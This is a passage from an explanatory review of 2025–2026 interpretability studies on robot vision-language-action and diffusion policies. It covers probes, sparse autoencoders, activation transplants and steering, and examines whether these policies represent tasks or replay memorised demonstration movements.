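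Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step, so that neither could explain the probe's accuracy. A π0.5 probe scored the correct frame higher in 94 percent of 4,605 pairs, against 50 percent with shuffled labels. Visible differences in the scene could still explain the result, and running the random projection on the same pairs would show how much they contribute.

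The result also depends on the benchmark. On RobotWin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, probes on π0.5's image encoder had an R² of 0.87 for new runs of familiar tasks but −0.85 for unseen tasks, which is far worse than always guessing the average. What the probes learned was specific to the tasks they were trained on.

The researchers also used a probe to choose π0.5's movements. At each decision, they sampled 16 candidate action chunks, tried the first five actions of each in the simulator, then restored the scene and executed the candidate the probe rated best. On a plate-pushing task, this raised the success rate to 44.3 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for the policy's usual choice and 33.7 percent for choosing among the candidates at random. The gain was smaller on a wine-rack task and almost zero on opening a drawer.

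These gains do not isolate the probe's contribution, because the selection rule also used the simulator's reward and preferred any candidate that had already succeeded. A selector without the probe would be a better comparison than random choice. The experiment shows that researchers can use the information, but not that π0.5 does. The probe's scores also barely reflected success at the requested task specifically. When the researchers swapped the instruction and kept the image, the probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7 percent of pairs.

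### Why physical quantities might lie along linear directions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to work on robot policies. In language models, researchers often find that a concept corresponds to one direction in the activations. Jeong and colleagues argue that for a robot, we also need to know how a physical quantity, such as the height of a mug, will change if the robot carries out a particular chunk of actions.

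Let x be the physical state, u the chunk, F(x, u) the state that results, and ψ the quantity of interest. They look for a list of numbers λ(x) that depends only on the state and a list γ(u) that depends only on the actions, such that

ψ(F(x, u)) = λ(x) · γ(u).

If λ(x) is the policy's representation, then each chunk has its own linear probe γ(u), which reads off what that chunk would do.

The argument assumes that the controls enter the laws of motion linearly:

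x′ = f₀(x) + u₁f₁(x) + … + uₘfₘ(x)

It also assumes that a mathematical series called the Chen–Fliess expansion converges well over the relevant states. The expansion writes the outcome as a sum of products,

ψ(F(x, u)) = Σ c(x) S(u),

where each coefficient c depends on the starting state and each S is an integral over the actions. Together, the integrals record how much of each action occurred and in what order. Cutting the sum off after enough terms leaves a small error. The coefficients then form λ(x), the integrals form γ(u), and the sum is their dot product. The same λ can serve several quantities if it is long enough to include the coefficients for all of them.

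Jeong and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified vehicle that has speed v, heading θ and turning rate ω, and whose sideways position p changes at the rate θv. After one second, its sideways position is

p + θS₁ + S₂₁,

where S₁ is the distance driven and S₂₁ measures turning followed by driving. If p = 0, θ = 0.1, v = 1 and ω = 0.2, then S₁ = 1 and S₂₁ = 0.1, so the vehicle ends up 0.2 to the side. The state contributes the list (p, θ, 1), and the actions contribute (1, S₁, S₂₁).

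The theorem proves that a suitable representation exists, but Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove training will produce it. Such an expansion also needs smooth laws of motion, which are hard to reconcile with grasping because forces change abruptly on contact.

Steering, which means pushing the activations in a chosen direction to change behaviour, requires a further assumption about the policy. Suppose that the probability of each chunk is proportional to a base probability times exp(λ · S(u)). Moving λ by α along the right direction then multiplies each chunk's probability by exp(αψ), before rescaling so that the total is 1. Chunks that lead to a high ψ become more likely, and the average of ψ changes at the rate

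dE[ψ]/dα = Var(ψ).

Variance is never negative, so the average never falls. Real VLAs do not calculate probabilities this way, and Jeong and colleagues present the formula as an abstraction.

The idea was tested on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs actions in chunks of eight, using one LIBERO task with a white mug and a yellow-and-white mug. The experiment ran 32 candidate chunks from each of 404 states. A probe that combined the activations with the actions predicted how far the mugs would move with an R² of 0.90 to 0.98. A simpler probe, built on the assumption that a chunk has the same effect in every state, reached 0.80 to 0.95. The evidence for the theory is the fairly small gap between the two probes, and much of that gap could come from whether the gripper is already holding the mug.

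A direction that a probe uses to read a quantity does not necessarily control it. Finding a direction that would raise a mug required calculating how changes in the last layer affect the actions the network outputs. Shifting the layer's activations along that direction changed the chosen quantity as predicted in 138 of 140 states, typically by about a centimetre. The direction from an ordinary probe of the current state often moved the quantity the wrong way.

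Steering OpenVLA-OFT towards the white mug for 2.4 seconds left the gripper 9 cm from it, and steering away left it 20 cm from the mug, compared with 11.8 cm without steering. Steering towards the other mug brought the gripper only 2.8 cm closer to that mug, and the robot still headed for the white one. So steering adjusted the path but did not replace the goal. The steering directions are calculated backwards from the action output, and this method might find directions that change the path even in a policy with no lasting representation of a mug.

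### When the instruction names another object

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether the named object determines the robot's goal. In LIBERO-Object, each scene contains several groceries, and the usual instruction for that scene always asks for the same one. The test kept the scene but asked for another object that was visible and within reach. Each of these objects had been a target in the training data, but in other scenes. The experiment covered two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future images. The same test was run with the two VLAs on a real robot in six scenes.

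| Setting | Policy | Went for new target | Completed new task | Went for old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
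| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

A policy that can pick up ketchup in one scene and milk in another usually fails to pick up the ketchup in the scene where it can pick up the milk. Ordinary testing would not reveal this problem, because all four policies succeed in at least 98 percent of LIBERO-Object trials with the usual instructions. In the terms of Evans's argument, such a policy behaves more like a robot with a separate structure for each practised task than like one that can combine any object with any scene.

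The policies do make some use of language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2 to 64.9 percent in LIBERO-Object and from 98.0 to 11.7 percent in LIBERO-Goal. The tasks in LIBERO-Goal differ in what the robot should achieve, so the scene probably gives little indication of the task and the policy had to learn to rely on the words. Changing the instruction also altered the movements that the researchers read out from intermediate layers, but they measured only the size of the change, not whether it was towards the new target.

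Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, averaged over the instruction's word tokens. The data covered 60 combinations of scene and named object in simulation and 36 on the real robot. The probes recovered the newly named object with essentially perfect accuracy on held-out examples, both before and after the policies' final training on the robot tasks. They recovered the scene almost as well.

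The result for the target is less surprising than it sounds, because the instruction names the object, so a probe on the raw words would also be perfect. The probes show that the backbone kept the name, but not that the name reached the action expert or was linked to the right object in the image. They also cannot show which object the policy was aiming for. In ordinary data, the robot goes for the named object, so probes for the named object and for the robot's goal would have the same labels. Only the data with swapped instructions can distinguish the named object from the robot's goal.

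To see how much the instruction affects the robot's movements, the researchers measured how much each input token contributes to the action expert. A transformer computes a vector from each token and multiplies it by the token's attention weight. The researchers added up these weighted vectors across layers and compared their lengths. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6 to 27.9 percent in LIBERO, 9.7 percent on the real robot and about 1.7 percent in RoboTwin. For GR00T N1.7, it was about 12 to 23 percent. Images or readings of the robot's own state contributed more.

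This measure does not explain the failures very well. π0.5's instruction share was almost three times higher in LIBERO than on the real robot, but the model went for the new target about as rarely in both. A small contribution from the instruction can also determine which object the robot chooses, since choosing among six objects takes little information. Jiang and colleagues give one suggestive example, in which the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. Attention from the words for the new target stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the attention caused the mistake.

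Their comparison of π0.5 before and after its final training is more informative. They split the activations at the instruction's words into 12 components and measured how much each varied with the scene and with the named object:

U(scene) = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

U(target) = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene)

Each U is the variation that one factor explains beyond the other. After training, all 12 components depended more on the scene and less on the target at every analysed layer from the second onwards, although the target was still perfectly readable. This fits the behaviour, but an intervention would be needed to show that the change causes it.

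The policies' activations therefore contain information about the named object, but tests mostly fail to show that the policies use it. These results don't show whether researchers could redirect the policies by transplanting activations from another run.

### Finding features without choosing labels

Each of these probes looks for something that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead. A network can represent more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number may mix several of them. The autoencoder tries to undo the mixing by rewriting the activation vector h as

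h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a learned direction, called a feature, and each z is its strength at that moment. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. One feature might be active only while a gripper is closing. The method needs no labels, but someone must still work out what each feature means.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on OpenVLA and π0.5. For OpenVLA, the autoencoders rewrote 4,096 activations as combinations of 32,768 features, with about 64 active at a time. The researchers first replaced the original activations with the reconstruction to check whether the policy still worked. In one middle layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9 percent of the variance, but the success rate fell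 from 68 percent to zero, so the missing 0.1 percent evidently contained something the policy needed. Replacing the activations in π0.5 had hardly any effect.

Because of such losses, Jin and colleagues changed one feature at a time and left the unexplained part of the activation in place. To choose features, they used an algorithm that found turning points in the gripper's path, grouped similar ones (such as grasps or releases) within each task, and ranked features by whether their activity changed at those moments.

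Silencing one of the five top-ranked features in OpenVLA's last layer reduced success from 68.0 to 48.8 percent on average, while silencing randomly chosen features had no effect. Silencing a single feature in π0.5's backbone barely affected success, but silencing a top-ranked feature in its action expert usually reduced success to almost zero. Silencing random features in the action expert caused much smaller losses, from about 1 to 23 percentage points.

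### Whether features recur across tasks

Jin and colleagues also compared how much performance fell on the task they had used to find a feature with how much it fell on other tasks in the same group. The drops were nearly identical, so they suggest that many of the top-ranked features take part in computations that the tasks share.

The features may well recur, but this is weak evidence for a common cause in Evans's sense, because the damage was not specific to one family of tasks. A gentler edit, amplifying one feature in π0.5's action expert by 50%, had a more specific effect. The robot lifted a bowl about 7 cm higher and still succeeded in all 20 attempts. But another feature with a similar effect came from the random comparison group, so the ranking by events was not needed to find such a feature.

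Swann and colleagues (2026) had been more pessimistic about recurrence in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that Swann's team found most features were memorised, meaning active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one feature in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in two hundred.

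Ahmed and colleagues blame the method used by Swann and colleagues, who averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before training the autoencoder. Averaging mixes the image, the instruction and the coming action. Ahmed and colleagues instead encoded every token separately. They then gave a feature a label from a fixed list, such as "gripper closing next", only if the label was true almost every time the feature was active. The label also had to hold in episodes that weren't used to choose it.

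Some of the feature names stayed accurate for new starting positions and for an unseen task. The researchers also forced named features to high values in OpenVLA. For twelve of fourteen kinds of motion, this raised the share of steps in which the arm made the named motion from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Random features of equal size did not steer the arm. The named features do well on the tests of reuse and predicted effect, but only for simple movements. An arm moves down in many tasks, so a feature for moving down could recur in all of them without amounting to a skill such as putting a bowl on a plate.

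The two findings are also compatible, because Swann and colleagues report the share of features that are general, while Ahmed and colleagues show that a useful number of general features exist. If one in two hundred features were general, a dictionary of 32,768 would still contain about 160 of them.

Ahmed and colleagues used the named features to detect failures as the robot worked. For π0.5, their detector separated failed from successful runs slightly better than one that used the full activations, and it raised half as many false alarms. The names can also help explain a failure. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the failure seems to come from closing the gripper too early, which an observer could not easily distinguish from an error in locating the bowl.

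Features for target objects can affect a policy's choice too. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search for such features in about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes of a VLA called MolmoAct2. Each feature may be a small block of directions instead of a single one, because quantities such as a hand's position vary in several dimensions. In one test, two objects sat at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction was to pick up one of them. Editing about two blocks in an early layer, at the noun's token, redirected the predicted reach to the other object. In new scenes, these edits reproduced 84 percent of the effect of replacing the full activations.

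Here the named object helps control the action, unlike in most of the trials by Jiang and colleagues. The experiment measured the first predicted movements, not completed grasps, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder did almost as well with three or four features. Still, the gap between encoding and control seems avoidable in a VLA. It may depend on whether training included scenes in which only the instruction determined which object to take.

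### What reinforcement training might change

None of these measurements compares a VLA before and after reinforcement learning. The change from target to scene that Jiang and colleagues found followed further training on demonstrations. In Allchin's preliminary run with a language model, the relevant state was readable before reinforcement learning began and remained readable after performance collapsed, which is a reason not to expect a probe to reveal the effect of reward. Reinforcement learning may do more to change which information affects the action than to create that information.

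Reinforcement may or may not close the gap between the instruction and the action, depending on the tasks. If each scene always comes with the same target, a policy that ignores the noun receives full reward. Training then does not favour using the noun, and could strengthen the policy's reliance on the scene. If the target changes while the scene stays the same, only a policy that uses the instruction can succeed consistently.

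Even then, the policy must sometimes succeed for reward to have anything to reinforce. With the new instructions, π0.5 completed the task in 11.5 percent of simulated trials, which should provide plenty of successes. GR00T N1.7 completed it in 0.5 percent, and FastWAM in none. Those two would probably need some demonstrations with changed targets first, or a partial reward for approaching the right object.

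A fair experiment would train one copy of π0.5 with reinforcement learning on such scenes and another on demonstrations of the same tasks. Researchers could then test whether each copy follows new instructions in unseen scenes, whether U(target) recovers, and whether changing the noun's representation redirects the arm. A probe's accuracy at identifying the named object would not help compare the copies, because it was already nearly perfect when the robot was picking up the wrong object.

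## Robot policies that replay demonstrations

Suppose a probe finds the same pattern of activations whenever a robot picks up a mug, and editing the pattern changes what the arm does. The pattern could be a state for the task of picking up the mug wherever it stands, or for a remembered movement that takes the gripper to where the mug stood in the demonstrations. The robot behaves the same way in both cases as long as the mug is where it was in the demonstrations.

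A policy that only replayed memorised movements would have something like what Ryle called a habit, since each performance would copy an earlier one. It would still have standing states, because its weights would store the movements and the same activations would recur whenever it repeated one. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) makes a similar distinction between memorised and general sparse-autoencoder features. It divides the general features into those that follow the current phase, such as grasping, and those that help predict what will happen next.

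Remembered movements are especially likely in policies that learn by imitation, such as most VLAs and the smaller robot policies known as diffusion policies.

### How a diffusion policy produces an action

To train a diffusion policy, researchers take a recorded sequence of actions, add random noise to it, and adjust a network until it can predict the noise from the noisy sequence and the camera images. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time:

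xₖ₋₁ = α(xₖ − γ ε(xₖ, k, o) + z)

Here xₖ is the action sequence with k denoising steps left, o is the current observation, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and z is a small amount of fresh noise. A fixed schedule sets α, γ and the size of z. After the last step, the robot carries out the finished sequence, takes new images and repeats the process.

These policies work well, which is puzzling. A typical one has over 100 million parameters but learns from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers usually keep training it to fit those demonstrations closely, long after its error on held-out demonstrations has begun to rise. Rising held-out error is normally a sign that a network is memorising its data and will do badly on anything new.

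He, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that diffusion policies work because they memorise their training data. On their hypothesis, the network finds the training image whose internal representation is closest to that of the current image and recalls the actions recorded with it, like a lookup table with a row for each recorded moment.

There is a theoretical reason to think diffusion policies might replay demonstrations. He et al. cite earlier work showing that the usual training objective for diffusion models has an exact best solution, which can only reproduce training examples. A diffusion model therefore produces something new only to the extent that it falls short of that solution.

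One example of this uses points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters, trained on 20 of these points, learned to turn noise into those same 20. When trained on 100,000 points, it reproduced the whole outline.

### Cups, cats and dogs

To test the hypothesis on a robot, He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup. They gave it one demonstration for each of 30 evenly spaced cup positions, with none in a square in the middle of the workspace. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist.

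They then measured how closely each path that the policy produced matched a recorded one:

S = 1 − d₁ / d₁₂

Here d₁ is the average distance from the policy's path to the nearest recorded path, and d₁₂ is the distance between the nearest and second-nearest recorded paths. If the two recorded paths are 4 cm apart, a policy path 0.2 cm from the nearest one scores 0.95, and a policy path halfway between them scores 0.5.

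When the cup was in a training position, the score was close to 1. When the cup was between training positions, the policy closely reproduced the path to one of the neighbouring positions instead of aiming between them. It also stayed close to recorded paths when the researchers slowly moved the cup through the empty square or out of the fixed camera's view.

In one test, a picture of a cat or a dog replaced the fixed camera's image, and the policy still produced a path that closely resembled one from training. With unfamiliar images in general, it tended to produce the same one or two paths.

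The test with cups placed between training positions is more informative than the test with cat and dog pictures. A policy with a general ability to reach for cups should have moved the arm between two familiar positions when the cup was there. But even that policy would have learned only reaching movements, so it might well make one when shown a cat. The wrist camera also still showed the real scene during the picture test, with the cup in a training position.

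### A policy that is a lookup table

He and colleagues also built a policy that explicitly looks up and replays recorded actions, as they suspect diffusion policies do. Their Action Lookup Table (ALT) stores the demonstrations and uses a small network to give every recorded moment a code. The network was trained to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same moment and different codes to different moments. While the robot works, ALT encodes the current camera images, finds the most similar stored code, and carries out the actions that followed that moment in the demonstration. If the best match is poor, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar and the robot does something safe instead.

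With the cup in its training positions, ALT and the diffusion policy both completed the task every time. ALT took about 0.009 seconds to choose its actions, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and needed 45.5 megabytes instead of 5.3 gigabytes.

A cruder table that compared images pixel by pixel completed the task only 63.3 percent of the time using the same demonstrations. Slowness is unlikely to be the reason, since the table was much faster than the diffusion policy. Some of the ability therefore seems to come from matching the current view to the right recording, not just from the recorded movements.

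ALT's success shows that a lookup table is enough for this task, but not that the diffusion policy contains one, because systems with different internal structures can behave alike, as Evans's two speakers do. The lookup-table idea has had some practical influence. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) cites evidence that retrieving recorded trajectories can compete with diffusion policies, and describes a method that keeps the demonstrations available while the robot works.

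ALT would also do well on two of the usual tests for a standing state. Its codes must differ with the cup's position for it to retrieve the right demonstration, so a probe could probably find the position in them. If researchers replaced the code for a cup on the left with the code for a cup on the right, the arm would go right, as predicted. A code halfway between the two would be a more revealing test. A policy with a general ability to reach should then aim between the two positions, but ALT can only choose one recording or another.

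He and colleagues limit their claim to small numbers of demonstrations and don't know whether the results would hold for larger sets. They think policies trained on enough data could eventually learn to generalise, but collecting that much data for robots remains difficult. Even in their own examples, the networks did more than memorise. A large network trained on a few points from an ellipse filled in the short gaps between neighbouring points and failed only across the wide ones. A policy trained on demonstrations with cups placed a centimetre apart might similarly handle the positions in between.

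### Writing one task's activations into another

VLAs learn from much more data than the cup-grasping policy, so they might have learned tasks rather than movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this by transplanting activations from one task to another.

They first recorded a policy's activations during a successful run of task A. Then they started task B, with B's scene and B's instruction, and overwrote the activations in certain layers at every time step t:

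h_B(t) ← h_A(t)

In π0.5, they did this in the last two of the 18 layers of the action expert, the part that produces movements. If B ran longer than the recording of A, the overwriting stopped and the policy continued on its own.

Grant and colleagues reasoned that if the recorded activations represent a task, the policy should perform that task on the objects in scene B. If the activations represent a movement, the arm should repeat its path from scene A regardless of what is in front of it.

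To measure which task the arm followed, they compared the direction of its action at each step with the actions from ordinary runs of A and B. They used the cosine, which is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

Δ = cos(action, A's action) − cos(action, B's action)

For example, if the cosines are 0.9 and 0.3, Δ is 0.6 and the step counts for A. A Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 counts as a tie. The override rate is the share of non-tied cases that go to A. The formula applies to single steps, but the main results are shares of episodes.

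| Policy | Episodes | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (different measure) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Excluding ties makes no difference for π0.5, where only 0.3 percent of steps were ties. It makes a large difference for X-VLA, a model with about a billion parameters, where 60 percent were ties, so the 99.8 percent rate covers only about 40 percent of X-VLA's steps. SmolVLA, which is half the size of X-VLA, has the same rate in both columns because its episodes were scored by a method that allows no ties.

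The fall from 57.0 to 6.7 percent for GR00T N1.5 has another cause. The lower figure comes from 180 episodes and compares the velocity of the robot's hand instead of its commanded actions. Only 5.6 percent of steps were ties on that measure, so discarding them could raise the rate to at most about 7 percent (6.7 / 94.4). Whether GR00T N1.5 counts as following task A therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

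An episode can also count as an override without the robot completing task A, or even making A's movement in the right order. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps before transplanting them into π0.5, between 70 and 87 percent of episodes still counted as overrides. The override rate seems to measure mainly whether the arm is heading in A's general direction. The shape of the whole path is better evidence, and in 87 percent of 338 episodes the path was closer to A's than to B's.

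### The same experiment on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it then succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. They used two tasks for the transplants, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

When the instruction was to move the toy, activations from the stacking task made the arm stack the blocks in 26 of 26 rollouts. When the instruction was to stack the blocks, activations from the toy task made the arm move the toy in 18 of 26 rollouts. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without a transplant, the arm never performed the wrong task. With random activations of the same size, it did so once in 48 rollouts.

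The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper there and released. It picked up another block if one was there and otherwise closed on empty air. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues transplanted what they call a "coordinate-bound motor program", a computation that reproduces a path to fixed places in the workspace. They acknowledge that the places might instead be fixed relative to the scene. They did not try moving the whole simulated scene together, which could have distinguished the two.

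### Why a redirected arm is not evidence of a skill

The transplants do well on the test of predicted effect. The arm made the movement the researchers had predicted, and random activations of equal size did not have the same result.

But a skill has to produce different movements in different circumstances. Ryle's marksman could still hit a target that had moved, whereas the transplanted activations failed when the toy was in a different place. They produced the same path in every scene, so they transferred a movement rather than an ability to handle toys. By Evans's standard, a state for the toy should also help the robot push it, tip it or pick it up somewhere else.

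This experiment also required researchers to supply more than the maze and ant experiments did. The maze agents needed only one transplanted hidden state, and the simulated ant needed only one fixed matrix for each subgoal. Here, the researchers supplied new activations at every step, and these already contained the result of A's perception and planning.

### Would any policy have replayed the movement?

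The replay in π0.5 has a simpler explanation. The two overwritten layers are the last ones before the network produces an action, so once they contain A's activations, nothing about scene B can affect the network's corrections. Even a policy that could pick up toys perfectly anywhere would then repeat A's movement.

Like a diffusion policy, π0.5 refines random numbers, ε, with a series of corrections that it calculates from its activations. If V is the sum of the corrections, an ordinary action in task A is

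a_A = ε_A + V_A.

With A's activations written into the last layers, the corrections in task B are also V_A, so the new action is

a = ε_B + V_A = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A).

If both runs start from the same random numbers, the last term is zero and the policy produces exactly A's action. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation and reused the random numbers on the real arm. The arm therefore received its recorded commands, which is enough to explain why it went to the recorded position every time.

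The random activations do not rule this out, because they contain no recorded movement to replay. They do show that a large disturbance won't produce task A by itself.

Another experiment supports the simpler explanation. Grant and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and the transplants overrode all 54 episodes each time. They conclude that too little data does not explain the coordinate-bound programs. But if overwriting the last layers determines the action, the result would be the same whatever the policy had learned.

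The researchers also blended the recorded activations with the policy's own, in proportions α and 1 − α. The arm followed A in 4 of 35 episodes at α = 0.25 and in 34 at α = 0.5. The second result is weaker evidence than an even blend would suggest, because they blended two layers in succession and so diluted the policy's own signal twice. Ignoring what the second layer adds, the share of that signal that survives is (1 − α)², or 56 percent at α = 0.25 and 25 percent at α = 0.5. The arm switched to A at about the point where A's signal became the larger one, as one would expect from mixing two sets of commands.

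The difference between π0.5 and SmolVLA may have a similar cause. In SmolVLA, the researchers could overwrite only what part of each layer added to the activations, so information about scene B could bypass the overwritten part. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower override rate to the way it interleaves vision and language with movement, but the less complete overwriting could also explain it.

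In a real-arm run without a transplant, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm and gave π0.5 the ordinary instruction for task A. The arm reached for the object in its new position, so the unmodified policy could adjust to a change of that size. The transplant removed this ability because it overwrote the layers through which information about the object's position had to pass.

VLAs can still do badly when objects are moved. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which changing objects' positions reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98 percent to 8–38 percent. Those failures are better evidence of remembered movements than the transplants are, because nobody forced the policy to repeat anything. But a policy can also fail because it misjudges where the object is. Success rates alone cannot distinguish that from replay, so one would have to check whether the arm went to the object's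 old position.

### Supplying a goal and leaving the movement to the policy

The same researchers ran another experiment that avoids the problem of forced replay. They replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless words and edited only an early layer of its vision-language backbone, at the positions of those words. The rest of the network could still respond to the scene and had to produce the movement itself.

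The edit added a single direction to the activations, calculated from the difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with filler. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the real instruction, 12 without an edit, 6 with a random direction and 2 with a direction from another task.

This is much better evidence for a state that represents a task, because one fixed direction was enough to make the policy carry out a whole series of movements. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, although some needed a separate change at each word's position. They did not work in OpenVLA-OFT.

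The ten tasks for π0.5 all took place in the same scene, where the image alone does not determine the task. In scenes where the image suggests a target, π0.5 often encodes the named object but does not act on it, so the same edit might have less effect. The researchers also calculated each direction in the scene where they used it, so the direction might represent "put the bowl on the plate", or it might select a memorized path from the bowl's usual place to the plate's. They could test this by moving the bowl, applying the same direction, and comparing the result with that of the real instruction in the new layout.

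### Changing speed and height

Earlier work on steering VLAs changed how a robot moved rather than what it did. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, began with the weights instead of the activations. Part of each transformer layer computes a weighted sum,

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ,

in which training has fixed the vectors w, and the strengths f depend on the current input. Each w can be read as a list of the words it would make most likely if it were the model's final output. For some vectors, the top words were forms of "slow", and for others they were forms of "up" or "low".

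The vectors w are part of the weights, so this method examines stored structure more directly than a probe does. But the word lists don't show what the vectors do in a robot, so Häon and colleagues set the strengths of selected groups of vectors to a fixed value while the policy ran.

In simulation, activating "fast" vectors made OpenVLA's arm move 27.73 percent further on average than activating "slow" vectors. On a real UR5 arm, the researchers used π0-FAST, a VLA that generates its actions as tokens. Activating six "low" vectors produced the lowest paths as the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, and activating six "slow" vectors produced the slowest movements towards a plate. The "high", "fast" and random vectors had little effect compared with no intervention. Activating the vectors worked better than adding the words to the written instruction.

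The evidence for speed on the real arm is indirect. Häon and colleagues had the arm carry out only the unsteered policy's actions, so that every version received the same inputs, and recorded what the steered versions would have done at each step. They measured height, however, on paths that the arm completed.

These edits don't force a replay, because the rest of the policy keeps responding to the scene. But Grant and colleagues point out that steering one feature with the task held fixed can't show whether a policy is acting on an object or on the place where the object stood in training. For example, a policy could carry a penguin low whether it located the penguin or went to where the penguin stood in training.

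Steering may also have selected among remembered movements. Häon and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations at each of three heights, and others at three speeds. A policy that had memorised all of them could respond to the "low" vectors by choosing a low movement. But none of the instructions in these demonstrations mentioned height or speed, so the link between the word "low" and a low path must have come from somewhere else, probably the model's earlier training.

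Training a single policy to carry the penguin at all three heights, but a toy seal only at the greatest height, would test how far this link extends. If activating the "low" vectors also lowered the seal's path, the policy would have combined a way of moving and an object that never appeared together in its demonstrations.
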